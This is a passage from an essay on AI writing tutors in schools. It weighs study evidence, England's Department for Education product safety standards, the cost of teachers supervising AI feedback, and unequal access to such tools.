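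Without a comparison class, Zhu and colleagues can't show that using both AI and classmate feedback was better than using either alone. Seven of the ten students sent the AI five or fewer messages, and the other three sent 14 or more. The students also received about 41 comments each from classmates. Most were doctoral students, and a ninth-grader might not get through half that many comments.

### Official standards for school products

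A teacher's rules are easier to keep if the product supports them. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out the standards that AI products "should meet to be considered safe for users in educational settings". The guidance is for companies that supply schools and colleges, but schools can also use it when choosing products. The department updated the standards in January 2026, and they now have sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation, as well as filtering, monitoring and privacy.

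The new section on cognitive development addresses dependence. The law firm Stone King's summary, *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, says the section responds to the risk of "cognitive offload". In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister said that the standards "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development". On harmful output, she said they "make sure pupils are directed to human support when that's what's needed". This matters for a writing tutor because students sometimes write about their own distress.

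Companies will find the aim for cognitive development much harder to meet than a rule about filtering. A company can test whether its product blocks violent content by asking it for some. But it would need to see what students write without the tutor to find out whether the tutor is replacing their thinking, and hardly any company has published such a test. The government also plans new benchmarks for education, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Young People* (2026). A benchmark could show whether a tutor refuses to write an essay, but not whether students learn more as a result.

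Nobody seems to have measured how many products meet the new standards. Tim Davies, writing for Connected by Data, suspects that many tools now in schools do not yet meet them (*Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, 2026). People are also still working out what the standards mean in practice. AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* asks for imagined examples of products and conversations, which the University of Oxford and the Department for Education will use to illustrate the standards online.

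The larger gap is that the standards cover only products developed for education, while most of the American teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey who used AI for schoolwork used general chatbots. If English teenagers are similar, the standards would not cover most of their AI use for schoolwork, however good they were.

### The cost of supervision

Teachers in the Zurich experiment had about 30 minutes for each assignment. At that rate, a teacher with a hundred essays would need 50 hours. Teaching assistants using FeedbackWriter spent about as long on each essay with AI suggestions as without them, though they wrote more in that time. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that the team is now studying whether AI can free assistants for office hours and individual help.

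Preparing FeedbackWriter also took time. The researchers refined it with two course instructors over two semesters, rewriting rubric items that the model had misread. That effort can be worthwhile in a course that assigns the same essay to hundreds of students every year, but probably not for a teacher with one class and a new assignment each month.

If teachers must check every AI comment, some students will realistically get no comments at all. If Leon's teacher must approve everything the tutor writes and has time for only two assignments a term, her students will get no feedback on the rest. The German teenagers revised better and felt more motivated with AI feedback than with none. A rule that protects students from occasional bad advice could therefore also keep them from making useful revisions. How much that matters depends on how good the tutor is.

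#### Who bears the cost

Limits can also affect students unequally. A ban in class has little effect on a student who has a paid chatbot at home and a parent to explain its advice, but it may remove the only feedback another student can get. *Relief or displacement?* (2025), a study of teachers' use of AI, notes that long-standing inequalities in resources and knowledge of AI affect who benefits from these tools.

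A school can reduce unequal access by giving every student the same tutor. The University of Technology Sydney has run its own feedback tool, AcaWriter, since 2015. Students can sign in with their university account at any hour, and the tool and the university's human writing support link to each other. In *AI-Assisted Writing in Education*, Shibani and Buckingham Shum (2024) warn that closed commercial software can worsen unequal access. Their university has published AcaWriter's code for others to use. The paper describes how they ran the tool but does not measure whether it narrowed any gap between students.

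Equal access to a tool doesn't guarantee equal supervision. In the Turkish trial, the students who lost most had lower-performing teachers. Kirschner fears that this will hurt poorer students most because they more often have such teachers. However, the trial did not measure family income, and his source for the link between poverty and weaker teachers is a 2003 conference paper. The risk still matters because a school that can't find enough good teachers may be especially tempted to use AI in their place.

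Leon's teacher could check some of the comments rather than all or none. In Zurich the AI fell furthest behind teachers on argument, so she could spend five minutes on the argument of each student's draft and leave the other comments to classmates and the tutor. For a hundred students that would take a little over eight hours. Nobody has tested this division of labour, but it would give her time to help Leon with the gap between his first sentence and his last, which is where he needs it.
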